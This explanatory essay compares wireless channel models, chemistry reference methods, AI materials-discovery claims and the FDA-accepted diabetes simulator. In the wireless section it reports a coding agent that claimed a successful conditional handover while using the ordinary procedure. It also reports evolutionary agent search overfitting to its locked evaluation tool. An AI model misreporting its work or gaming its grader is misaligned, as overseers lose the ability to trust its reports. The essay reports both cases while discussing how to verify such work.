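Engineers sometimes change a channel model only to make it easier for different test equipment to produce similar results. Laboratories typically test a phone for about 20 seconds at each signal level, and equipment from different makers has to reach similar results in that time. So 3GPP's reduced version of the CDL, called the rCDL, fixes some values that the original draws at random. It also keeps only 12 of the original 24 clusters, because existing equipment can generate at most 12 delayed paths. Neither change makes the simulated channel more realistic, and Berrah and colleagues warn that the fixed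 values may consistently favour some ways of aiming the signal over others.

### Comparisons with measured channels

3GPP checked TR 38.901 against measurements between December 2023 and June 2025, concentrating on 7–24 GHz, a range that 6G networks may use. *Overview of 3GPP Release 19 Study on Channel Modeling Enhancements* (Poddar, Gold and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the data behind the model had come from below 6 GHz or above 24 GHz. The new data supported the formulas for average loss in the urban micro, office, rural and factory scenarios. However, the spread in delay and most of the spreads in direction needed updating in both the urban micro and urban macro scenarios. The data on average loss in the urban macro scenario were too limited and inconsistent to confirm or revise the formula, so 3GPP left it unchanged.

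Some of the evidence was simulated. *Measurement Campaigns, Datasets, and Curve Fitting* (Poddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ray-tracing results from Apple, Sony and ZTE alongside the measurements. Ray tracing calculates how signals reflect off and bend around the surfaces in a detailed model of a place. It can represent a particular street, but its results depend on how accurate the model and its materials are. 3GPP also fitted the updated values to the old and new data together, so a good match with those data is not an independent test. Its official spreadsheet includes data only for the parameters that changed, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the ones that were confirmed.

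Separate measurement campaigns give some idea of how large the errors are. *Wideband Channel Measurements in the Lower FR3 Band (6-12 GHz)* (2026) compared the factory model with measurements in a factory. With a clear line of sight, the fitted signal loss was within about 2 dB of the model's at every distance measured. In open space, moving from 10 to 12.6 metres from the transmitter adds 2 dB of loss. When something blocked the path, the measured loss was higher than the model's at most positions. This may be due more to the antennas than to an error in the model, since the measurement used narrow-beam antennas pointed at the obstacle, while the model assumes antennas that receive from all directions.

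Signal directions seem harder to model accurately. *Urban Macro/Microcellular Channel Characterization at 4.85 GHz* (2025) found that signals in Yokohama generally left the base station over a wider range of angles than 3GPP's model predicts and reached the receiver over a narrower one. The paper does not treat this mismatch as evidence of a general fault, because the model describes typical cities and Yokohama is one city. That is a fair reading, but it also means that no single measurement campaign can count for much against the model. A different statistical model, for links at 145 GHz, showed a similar weakness. *Stochastic High-Resolution Parameter-Based Channel Modeling for Sub-Terahertz Outdoor Device-to-Device Propagation* (2026) found that the distance between simulated and measured distributions was more than ten times as large for angles as for delays.

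The TDL has the most serious problem with directions. A base station with several antennas can send several streams of data at once if the signal has enough distinct paths to the phone. Berrah and colleagues, most of whom work at Orange, BT or Nokia, parked a vehicle 100–200 metres from a commercial base station in Martlesham Heath, England, and calculated the signal quality available to each stream. The CDL matched the measurements, but the TDL did not. In the TDL's basic setting, the strongest directions change at random within 2.5 milliseconds. In a setting that makes the antennas behave more alike, all of the signal seems to come from straight ahead. The measurements cover only one site, with four antenna ports at each end, but the fault is unlikely to be limited to that site because it follows from how the TDL is built. Laboratories could therefore agree on their TDL results and still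 be testing phones on an unrealistic channel.

### The AI Telco Engineer

In 2026 researchers at NVIDIA put a simulator to a more demanding use, evaluating thousands of algorithms written by AI agents. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis et al., 2026) describes the system, the AI Telco Engineer. One language model proposes ideas and passes them to 32 agents working in parallel, each in its own isolated container without internet access. The agents write, test and revise code, and the best results inform the next generation of ideas.

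Like the Berkeley agents that improved a processor, these agents cannot edit the evaluation tool that scores their code. The tool uses Sionna, NVIDIA's open-source library for simulating radio links. It returns one number for error performance and another for running time. The error score is

Score = average over signal levels of (candidate's block error rate / reference algorithm's block error rate)

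A candidate with 40% as many block errors as the reference at one signal level and 70% as many at the other would score 0.55, and lower scores are better. The tool estimates both error rates by Monte Carlo simulation, and these runs took up most of the system's time.

The first task was to write an equalizer, the part of a receiver that separates symbols the channel has mixed together. The equalizer was for OTFS, a type of transmission that engineers have proposed for fast-moving users. Over 60 generations, the agents produced 1,890 working equalizers with 1,114 distinct designs. The best score reached 0.496 in the ninth generation and then stopped improving, so the search turned to speed. For comparison with conventional methods, the researchers chose an equalizer that scored 0.549 and took 2.17 milliseconds per frame. It was 3.6 times as fast as UAMP, the strongest conventional method,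 which took 7.76 milliseconds, and it made fewer block errors. The comparison looks fair because Aït Aoudia and colleagues had tuned the conventional methods with the same software and used coding agents to speed them up. The run took about four days on 16 graphics processors, plus roughly $2,500 for the language model.

The running times were measured on real processors, but the error rates depend on the simulated channel. This channel had six paths with random delays and Doppler shifts, and did not come from TR 38.901. The tool gave every equalizer the exact channel, which a real receiver has to estimate. The largest Doppler shift corresponds to a speed of about 2,000 km/h. The winning equalizer's lead was therefore measured under severe but artificial conditions, and it might shrink with an imperfect channel estimate.

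The second task was harder because the agents had almost nothing to copy. Receivers normally estimate the channel from pilots, which are symbols they know in advance. In the comparison system, pilots took up two of every 14 symbol periods. An earlier system avoided pilots by sending an irregular set of 64 symbols and decoding them with a neural network, but engineers could not easily see how the network worked. The agents had to find an ordinary algorithm to replace the neural network.

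Over a small patch of time and frequency, the channel H is nearly constant, so the average of the received symbols' mth powers is roughly Hᵐ times the same average for the transmitted set. The transmitted set is known, so the receiver can divide by its average and take the mth root. This leaves m possible values of H, which differ only by a rotation. Because any rotation changes the irregular set, the receiver can pick the value that best fits the symbols it received.

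The agents developed this receiver on the channel model TDL-C, and the researchers then tested it on TDL-A and TDL-D. On both, it delivered about as much data as the neural network and more than the system with pilots, mainly because the symbol periods otherwise used for pilots could carry data. TDL-D has a clear line of sight and TDL-C does not, so the receiver was not fitted only to one channel. But all three models came from the same family and had the same delay spread and the same speeds, at most 3 metres per second. The TDL models' weakness in representing signal directions hardly matters here, because the link had only one antenna at each end.

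Aït Aoudia and colleagues warn that evolutionary search "will relentlessly try to optimize" whatever the evaluation tool measures, and may overfit to the tool's channel models or hardware. Locking the tool doesn't prevent this. They propose a separate validation tool, whose scores would be used only to detect overfitted algorithms and keep them out of later generations. They had not yet built one into the system.

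How much a validation tool would catch depends on how it differs from the first tool. New random draws from the same channel model would expose an algorithm that had adapted to particular draws, and other channel models would expose more. But if both tools assumed a perfect channel estimate, neither would expose an algorithm that relied on it, and any two simulators can share flaws of this kind. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* that neural networks may learn a simulator's artifacts instead of the physics. They want the simulator, its version, the channel model and the random seeds recorded for every dataset.

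### From the simulator to a radio

One of the agents' algorithms has gone beyond simulation. It performs link adaptation, which means choosing how much data to put in each transmission. Too much data makes blocks fail, and too little wastes capacity. The algorithm relies only on the receiver's acknowledgements, which show whether earlier blocks arrived, and has no measurement of signal strength.

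Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Telco Engineer*, scored candidate algorithms on 50 simulated journeys through Munich, with signal strengths computed by ray tracing. An algorithm had to keep the block error rate below 10% on every journey. On 50 new journeys through the same model of Munich, the best algorithm carried 3.43% more data than a well-tuned standard method. Each journey lasted 1.5 seconds, divided into 3,000 time slots of half a millisecond.

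An agent then converted the algorithm into a plugin for OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G system that can run real radios. A real connection can last for minutes, and ten minutes contain 1.2 million slots. As Cammerer explains, the algorithm had not been tested on such long sequences of acknowledgements while it was evolving, so the agent limited the algorithm's memory to the last 64. The tests had been too short to expose this problem, and a more accurate model of Munich would not have exposed it either. The 3.43% gain was measured on the version without the limit, so the new version needs to be evaluated separately.

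GENESIS, a project at Northeastern University, makes agents go through such steps every time. It gives them specifications and has them write features for 5G software, then test each feature in stages. Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026), in *GENESIS*, assign different faults to each stage:

| Stage | What the agents run | Faults it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software, with a simulated radio link | Code that won't compile, badly encoded messages, faulty logic |
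| Emulation | The same software on real hardware, with an artificial channel | Missed timing deadlines, incompatible equipment, trouble with several users |
| Over the air | Real radios, antennas and modems | Problems with real signals, movement and scale |

The last stage, called the "ground-truth tier", can provide ground truth only for what it actually tests. One feature tested was conditional handover, in which the network prepares a phone's switch to another cell in advance and the phone decides when to make it. In simulation, conditional handover worked in all five runs at every speed up to 200 km/h, while ordinary handover failed in three of five runs at 120 km/h and in all five at 200 km/h. In the over-the-air test, a person walked a modem on a cart across a laboratory. The modem switched cells as intended, which is good evidence that the feature works with commercial equipment. The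 evidence for its advantage at high speed still comes only from simulation, and five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 52%.

Testing on real radios doesn't fix a weak grader either. Melodia (2026), in *Open 6G*, describes a general-purpose coding agent that reported a successful conditional handover although it had used the ordinary procedure. The phone changes cells in both cases, so a test that checked only the phone's final cell would have accepted the false report. For the walking test, Aghayev and colleagues logged the sequence of events, including the network's preparation of the handover and the moment the phone carried it out.

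### Ranking rivals under an agreed model

Engineers who write standards mostly need to know which of two proposed algorithms works better, and a shared channel model suits that purpose. If both algorithms are tested on the same 10,000 random channels, neither gets an easier set. Some errors in the model also cancel in the comparison. A formula that underestimates signal loss by 2 dB makes both algorithms look too good, but their ranking will often still be correct.

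The ranking of proposals becomes unreliable when they differ in how they use something the model gets wrong. For example, phones send base stations coarse or detailed reports on the channel, which help the stations aim the signal. Berrah and colleagues found that simulations with the TDL did not show a clear difference in performance between the two kinds of report, whereas simulations with the rCDL did, given suitable settings. One of those settings is the spread of directions at the base station, which is about 39 degrees in the original CDL-C profile, but 3GPP set a target of about 26 degrees for the rCDL. Both figures came from measurements made under different conditions. A company that favours one kind of report therefore has reason to argue about the spread before anyone runs a comparison. Berrah and colleagues suggest defining several spreads, which would at least show when the better-performing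 kind of report depends on that choice.

An operator needs to know, for example, whether a new base station will cover a particular valley and how fast its customers' connections will be. A model without a map can give only typical figures for similar places. Ray tracing can predict results for the valley itself, but the operator still has to check them there. Operators therefore drive measuring equipment around a new site after switching it on, and adjust its antennas based on the results.

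## Reference calculations in chemistry

Chemists often judge a calculation by comparing it with one that takes more computation. They usually can't directly measure how strongly two molecules bind in empty space at absolute zero. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* that experiments include the effects of temperature and solvent, and that removing those effects introduces errors that are hard to quantify. Chemists therefore treat the slower calculation as ground truth for testing faster methods, which then supply the training data for neural networks.

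### Approximating the Schrödinger equation

The Schrödinger equation gives a molecule's energy from the positions of its nuclei and its number of electrons. Because every electron repels every other, the equation can't be solved one electron at a time, and an exact solution is infeasible for more than a few atoms. The simplest useful approximation, Hartree–Fock, treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. It leaves out correlation, the way electrons avoid each other from moment to moment. Correlation is a small part of the total energy, but it accounts for much of the attraction between neutral molecules.

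Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons in space, which is much simpler than a function of every electron's position. An exact formula for the energy exists in principle, but one of its terms is unknown. Chemists approximate that term, using one of hundreds of approximations called functionals. DFT's computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so it can handle a few hundred atoms. But chemists have no setting they can turn up to be sure of getting closer to the exact answer.

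Coupled cluster theory has such a setting. It starts from the Hartree–Fock wavefunction Φ and corrects it:

Ψ = exp(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …) Φ

T₁ accounts for single electrons moving to higher orbitals, T₂ for pairs moving together, T₃ for triples, and so on. Including every term makes the result exact. CCSD keeps the singles and doubles. CCSD(T), which chemists call the "gold standard", adds an estimate of the triples that takes less computation than treating them fully. CCSDT treats the triples fully, and CCSDT(Q) adds an estimate of the quadruples. The computing time for these last three methods grows as the seventh, eighth and ninth power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128, 256 and 512, respectively. Chemists also build the orbitals from a finite set of mathematical functions, called the basis set, so they repeat the calculation with larger sets and extrapolate.

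Diffusion Monte Carlo, the form of quantum Monte Carlo most relevant here, solves the equation by random sampling. The program tracks thousands of "walkers", each a complete arrangement of the electrons. It copies walkers where the energy is low and deletes them where it is high, until their distribution matches the lowest-energy wavefunction. The statistical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. But the wavefunction is positive in some regions and negative in others, and a count of walkers can't be negative. Chemists therefore take the boundaries between these regions, called nodes, from a simpler calculation and prevent walkers from crossing them. If the nodes are slightly wrong, more sampling won't remove the resulting error.

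### What chemical accuracy means

Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol or less chemical accuracy. The unit matters because energies enter the equilibrium constant K, which gives the balance between two states, through an exponential:

K = exp(−ΔG/RT)

Here ΔG is the difference in free energy between the states, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in ΔG changes K by a factor of exp(1.4/0.593), or about 10.6. If two forms of a molecule were present in equal amounts, a calculation with this error would predict 91% of one and 9% of the other. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes K by a factor of 5.4.

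This accuracy is hard to reach because a binding energy is a small difference between large numbers. Chemists calculate the energy of the pair and subtract the energies of the separate molecules. In one complex of 132 atoms, the binding energy is about a ten-thousandth of the total energy, so the errors in the totals must cancel almost perfectly.

### How the reference methods earned trust

Reference calculations are trusted partly because their results converge as the calculation improves. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* (Dral, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can also be compared with experiment. In ammonia, the nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogens, which splits an energy level by a measured 0.793 cm⁻¹. A neural network that reproduces CCSD(T) with a fairly large basis set gives 0.669 cm⁻¹,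 and extrapolating to an infinitely large basis set raises this to 0.754 cm⁻¹. The remaining 5% difference from experiment could come from the treatment of the nuclei as well as the electrons.

A method that agrees with a reference at one point may be less accurate elsewhere. Dral and colleagues found that plain CCSD reproduces the height of ammonia's energy barrier because its basis-set and correlation errors cancel there, but its errors are larger at other shapes of the molecule. Chemists therefore test methods on benchmark sets such as S66, a collection of 66 pairs of molecules.

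*Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) lists successful comparisons of Monte Carlo with experiment for two-layer graphene and for crystals of ice, carbon dioxide, ammonia and benzene. Monte Carlo had also agreed with coupled cluster on small organic molecules. This agreement is stronger evidence than calibration among telecom companies, whose simulators all implement one shared text. Coupled cluster and Monte Carlo make different approximations, so they are less likely to share a mistake.

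### The disagreement on large molecules

Al-Hamdani and colleagues extended the comparison to complexes of up to 132 atoms, using about 1.7 million processor-hours. They counted two results as inconsistent only if a gap of more than 0.6 kcal/mol remained after subtracting both error bars. For nine pairs of 22 to 24 atoms, the gap was never more than 0.1. Five of the eight larger complexes also agreed. The other three did not (binding energies in kcal/mol, rounded):

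| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | Monte Carlo | Gap after error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stacked coronene molecules (seven fused rings each) | 72 | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| DNA base pair on a sheet of 19 rings | 101 | 28.7 ± 1.0 | 24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Buckyball (60 carbon atoms) inside a molecular ring | 132 | 41.7 ± 1.7 | 31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

An error of 7.6 kcal/mol would change an equilibrium constant by a factor of about 370,000. The size of a complex doesn't by itself explain why the methods disagreed, since they agreed on one with 112 atoms. Tightening the numerical settings didn't close the gaps either, and each method appeared to have converged to a different answer.

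The disagreement also affected the testing of DFT. Al-Hamdani and colleagues tried two versions that differ in how they add dispersion, the attraction between fluctuating charges in neighbouring molecules. One version stayed within 1.1 kcal/mol of CCSD(T) on average, and the other within 1.5 kcal/mol of Monte Carlo. A chemist with only one of the references would have confidently chosen whichever version agreed better with it.

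### Which method is wrong

For hydrogen-bonded molecules, evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the disagreement between Monte Carlo and coupled cluster comes from Monte Carlo. The two methods differed by about 0.8 kcal/mol even on a pair of acetic acid molecules, which has only 16 atoms. Lambie and colleagues checked the approximations in both methods and found that none of the coupled-cluster ones came close to explaining the gap. When they used a more flexible wavefunction with better nodes in the Monte Carlo calculation, the binding energy fell from 20.1 to 19.7 kcal/mol, close to the coupled-cluster value of 19.5.

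In *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a way to improve the nodes with less computation and tested it on 12 pairs. For the hydrogen-bonded pairs, the average difference from CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For the pairs held together mainly by dispersion, better nodes lowered the total energies but left the binding energies almost unchanged.

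The large complexes in the table are mostly of this second type, for which CCSD(T) was the suspected source of error. In *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*, Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2025) first recalculated the coronene pair without the shortcuts that Al-Hamdani and colleagues had used for distant electrons. They got 21.1 kcal/mol, so the shortcuts did not explain the discrepancy. They then examined the "(T)" step, which omits a term for how other electrons rearrange and weaken the interaction between any given few. The term is small in small molecules but large in molecules whose electrons shift easily, and for a metal the (T) formula gives an infinite answer. Restoring the term, in a method called CCSD(cT), lowered the coronene result to 19.3 kcal/mol. The buckyball complex was too large to calculate this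 way, but a straight-line fit to smaller complexes gave 36.9 kcal/mol, which leaves a gap of 2.1 kcal/mol after error bars.

The new method, CCSD(cT), might be close to Monte Carlo for the wrong reason, because it approximates CCSDT, which leaves out quadruple excitations. In small complexes, CCSD(T) overestimates the contribution of triple excitations and ignores the quadruples, and the two errors largely cancel. Schäfer and colleagues accept that this cancellation occurs, but argue that in large, easily polarised complexes the overestimate grows to 20–30%, too much for the quadruples to offset.

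Fishman, Lesiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions*, tested that argument on pairs of molecules made of one, two, three or more rings in a row. The correlation part of the binding grows almost linearly with the number of rings, so they could calculate the most computationally demanding corrections for the smallest pairs and extrapolate. Full triples weakened the binding, but quadruples restored about half of the loss. They concluded that CCSD(T) binds these stacks about 3.4% too strongly. Extended to the buckyball complex, the error would be at most about 1.9 kcal/mol, compared with a raw difference of 10.6 kcal/mol between the methods. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs of benzene and naphthalene molecules, where quadruples cancel about 60% of the correction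 from full triples.

Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, later applied the approach to the coronene pair. Converted to kcal/mol, their results sit beside the others like this:

| Method | Binding energy of the coronene pair | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CCSD(T) | 20.7 ± 0.2 | Fishman and colleagues |
| CCSDT(Q), estimated | 19.9 ± 0.3 | Fishman and colleagues |
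| CCSD(cT) | 19.3 ± 0.5 | Schäfer and colleagues |
| CCSDT, estimated | 18.9 ± 0.4 | Fishman and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo | 18.1 ± 0.8 | Al-Hamdani and colleagues |

If CCSDT(Q) is nearly exact, CCSD(T) overbinds the coronene pair by about 0.8 kcal/mol and Monte Carlo underbinds it by about 1.8 kcal/mol. Fishman and colleagues attribute the underbinding to Monte Carlo's nodes, but Nakano and colleagues found that better nodes made almost no difference for smaller pairs of this type, so the explanation is still unproven. The CCSDT(Q) figure is an extrapolation that assumes coronene behaves like a row of six rings. *On the applicability of CCSD(T) for dispersion interactions in large conjugated systems* (Lambie, Kats and colleagues, 2024) reported no overbinding in a simplified model of the electrons. This earlier argument for CCSD(T) is weaker because the higher-order corrections in that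 model have the opposite sign from those in the fuller calculations.

The disagreement over coronene has therefore narrowed to 1 or 2 kcal/mol, and both methods probably have errors. The disagreement over the buckyball complex is much larger, and both proposed corrections are extrapolated from smaller molecules. Both methods can still serve as references for small organic molecules, where they agree to within a few tenths of a kcal/mol. At least one of them seems to be unreliable for large stacks of rings.

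### From reference calculations to neural networks

A machine-learned potential is a neural network or similar model that predicts atoms' energy and the forces on them from their positions. It runs far faster than DFT, so chemists can simulate more atoms for longer. Most are trained on DFT calculations. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents OMol25, probably the largest molecular training set, which researchers at Meta and other institutions assembled. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements, all with the same functional and basis set. Meta's *UMA* (2025) potentials, which cover both molecules and materials, were first trained on 75 million of these calculations.

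*Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) cites a benchmark of molecular energies on which four of the five most accurate machine-learned potentials, as of September 2025, were trained on OMol25. The five also ranked above popular density functionals. This is plausible even for networks that only imitate DFT, because the functional used to compute OMol25 is more accurate than many that chemists use every day.

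The errors in such a potential add up along the chain:

model − truth = (model − DFT) + (DFT − CCSD(T)) + (CCSD(T) − truth)

Suppose a network binds the coronene pair 0.2 kcal/mol more strongly than its DFT labels, and DFT binds it 0.9 kcal/mol more strongly than CCSD(T). Both figures are invented. If CCSD(T) itself overbinds by the 0.8 kcal/mol that it may, the network's total error is 1.9 kcal/mol. A test on DFT labels left out of training would show an error of only 0.2 kcal/mol, and training on more DFT labels would only bring the network closer to DFT. Errors of opposite sign could also cancel, in which case a network that fits DFT less well could be closer to the truth.

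Chemists can catch the first error by testing on molecules unlike those in the training set. Levine and colleagues warn that testing on a random split of the data doesn't show whether a model is useful in practice. They add tasks such as ranking a molecule's possible shapes and predicting how an interaction changes with distance. If the reference answers for these tasks also come from DFT, a good score can't reveal a fault in DFT. To find such a fault, chemists need CCSD(T) calculations on a sample of the same molecules, and to find the last error they need a still better method or an experiment.

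Chemists can find some bad labels without a more accurate method. In an isolated molecule, the forces on all the atoms must add up to zero, and if they don't, the calculation contains a numerical error. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) computed these sums for several molecular datasets, recalculated random samples, and found unexpectedly large uncertainties. Checking the sum is a form of code verification. It can show that a program solved the DFT equations imprecisely, but it can't detect a poor functional, which can still give forces that add up to exactly zero.

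Another option is to train the network on CCSD(T) directly. Because CCSD(T) takes so much computation, a common shortcut is to run a faster method and have the network learn only the difference between the two. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) uses this approach to apply what a network learned on molecules to solids. This removes DFT's error, but any overbinding by CCSD(T) remains.

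Dral and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, a potential can be more accurate than the method used to train it. They trained one network on ammonia energies from several methods and two basis sets, then put its predictions into a standard extrapolation formula. The average error was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data. However, they measured both errors against a more complete CCSD(T) calculation. This approach reduced the error from small basis sets, but not the error of CCSD(T) itself.

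Their second example is less convincing. Some functionals include an adjustable fraction of Hartree–Fock exchange, and Dral and colleagues trained a network on functionals with fractions of 0, 0.25 and 1. They then chose the fraction, 0.455, at which the network matched the CCSD(T) energy barrier for a hydrogen atom moving within a molecule. The error in that barrier was 0.05 kcal/mol, compared with 1.23 for the best training functional, but the low error is mostly a result of fitting the fraction to the same barrier.

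### AI-proposed crystals and the A-Lab

In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed new crystals, filtered them with neural networks, and used DFT to judge the stability of those that passed. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to materials in earlier databases. About 381,000 remained stable when also compared with each other.

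A crystal AB passes the test for being "stable" here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition, such as equal parts of A₂B and AB₂. The result therefore depends on which other crystals are in the database, and a newly discovered crystal can turn a pass into a fail even if the energy of AB was right. The calculation also usually assumes absolute zero and gives little information about how to make the crystal. Diamond fails this test at ordinary pressure because graphite has a lower energy, yet diamonds exist. A crystal that passes may never form if some other compound forms faster.

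Merchant and colleagues noted that other scientists had already made 736 of GNoME's structures independently. This is good evidence that DFT often identifies crystals that can be made. The count doesn't give a false clearance rate, because nobody had counted the failed attempts.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds chosen using DFT data from GNoME and the public Materials Project. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The other 29% had also passed the calculation, but the lab could not make them with the recipes it tried. These failures had several causes, including slow reactions and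 ingredients that evaporated, so most did not show that DFT had the energy wrong.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray evidence for the claimed successes and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns, which was used to grade the syntheses, was unreliable. The DFT calculations also left out disorder. They gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

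Heat favours disorder because random mixing lowers the free energy more at higher temperatures. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the reduction is RT ln 2 per mole of positions, or about 1.75 kcal/mol in a furnace at 1,000 °C. A calculation at absolute zero leaves this out, so DFT could be right that the ordered crystal has the lowest energy, and the furnace could still produce the disordered one.

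Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab's research, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did plan and carry out the experiments, but it doesn't support the claim that the products were new, because the software can misidentify a powder that the robots made successfully.

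In a separate criticism of GNoME, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many proposals were close variants of known crystals, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by the GNoME paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that others had made. Those syntheses support the stability predictions but don't show that the materials are useful, which the DFT test wasn't designed to measure.

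## The diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal tests

A wrong prediction about an insulin dose can injure someone, whereas a wrong DFT prediction that a crystal is stable wastes some powder and furnace time. Even so, in January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials. In April the agency allowed a trial in people based on simulations alone.

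People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The usual glucose target is 70 to 180 mg/dL. High glucose damages blood vessels over years, but low glucose can cause seizures or death within hours, because the brain stores only a few minutes' supply. Insulin from a pump also acts slowly, so an algorithm that keeps responding to high glucose after a meal can give a second and third dose before the first has worked.

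### What FDA accepted

The simulator's developers asked the FDA to let them use it instead of animals in their own tests of dosing algorithms. The FDA agreed, and the simulator went on record there as a master file, which later applications can cite. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, call it premature to say that the simulator has FDA approval, and describe its status as closer to "acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments". They also write that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

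FDA acceptance of both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor was also limited to simulations of a single meal, according to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). Users could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would not be realistic.

### How a virtual patient works

The simulator tracks the glucose in a patient's blood (Gp) and in tissues that respond more slowly (Gt), both in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

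dGp/dt = liver output + absorption from food − use by brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = k₁Gp − k₂Gt − use driven by insulin

The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe glucose moving between the two compartments. After a delay, insulin lowers the liver's glucose output and raises the tissues' glucose use. Other equations describe how food moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin passes from the skin into the blood. Each virtual patient has its own values for 26 parameters, such as how strongly the liver responds to insulin.

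Ordinary blood tests can't determine all 26 parameters, because many combinations would produce the same glucose curve. The developers used data from 204 people who had eaten a meal containing a chemical tracer while receiving two more tracers by infusion. The tracers let the developers estimate the separate flows of glucose and so fit the equations to each person. None of the 204 had diabetes, so the developers kept the variation between people but changed some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. They made children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive than adults. Then they drew parameters at random for 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children.

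A simulated sensor and pump connect the patient to the algorithm. The sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose, and an error in one reading tends to persist into the next. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 people. About 69% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL.

After a run, the program reports the share of time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL, below 70, below 50, above 180 and above 300. It has no built-in pass mark, so people have to decide how much time below 70 is acceptable. *Diabetes Technology*, a later review, reports that simulating one patient's day takes under two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 patients would take less than ten minutes.

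Developers can also simulate accidents they could never stage with a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a faulty pump that emptied its reservoir, 300 units of insulin, at full speed. A patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes, while an insensitive one took more than two hours. Designers can use such figures to work out how quickly an alarm has to sound.

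### What the accepted version missed

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the virtual patients in three ways. They compared how much insulin's effects varied among virtual and real patients, and they reproduced glucose curves from children in one trial and from adults with mildly low glucose in others. Visentin wrote in a 2016 doctoral thesis at Padova that nobody had ever validated the simulator against people with type 1 diabetes. That seems too strong given these checks, but Kovatchev and colleagues published no error figures for the reproduced curves.

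Visentin's own comparison was much more thorough. It used 24 adults with type 1 diabetes who had each spent two nights in hospital, eating dinner and breakfast, which gave 96 glucose curves. For each curve, Visentin gave the same meal and the same insulin to the 100 virtual adults and picked the one whose glucose matched best. When real glucose was normal or high, more than 99% of the simulated values were accurate or had only harmless errors, in both versions of the simulator. Low glucose was different:

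| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Average share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Simulated values accurate or harmlessly wrong when real glucose was low | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

The version the FDA accepted was therefore weakest on the most dangerous outcome, and it erred on the unsafe side. Picking the best of 100 virtual patients is a lenient test, which makes the 2008 result look worse and the 2013 result less impressive. The table doesn't give a false clearance rate for algorithms, because a developer runs an algorithm on every virtual patient, including the very sensitive ones, and might still see the danger.

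One cause was a mistake in the 2008 model, which left out the way insulin's effect grows in real patients as glucose falls to low levels. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect on the tissues by 1 + r₁ × risk, where r₁ is one of the patient's parameters and "risk" rises from zero at the patient's usual glucose level to a maximum at 60 mg/dL. It also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels drop.

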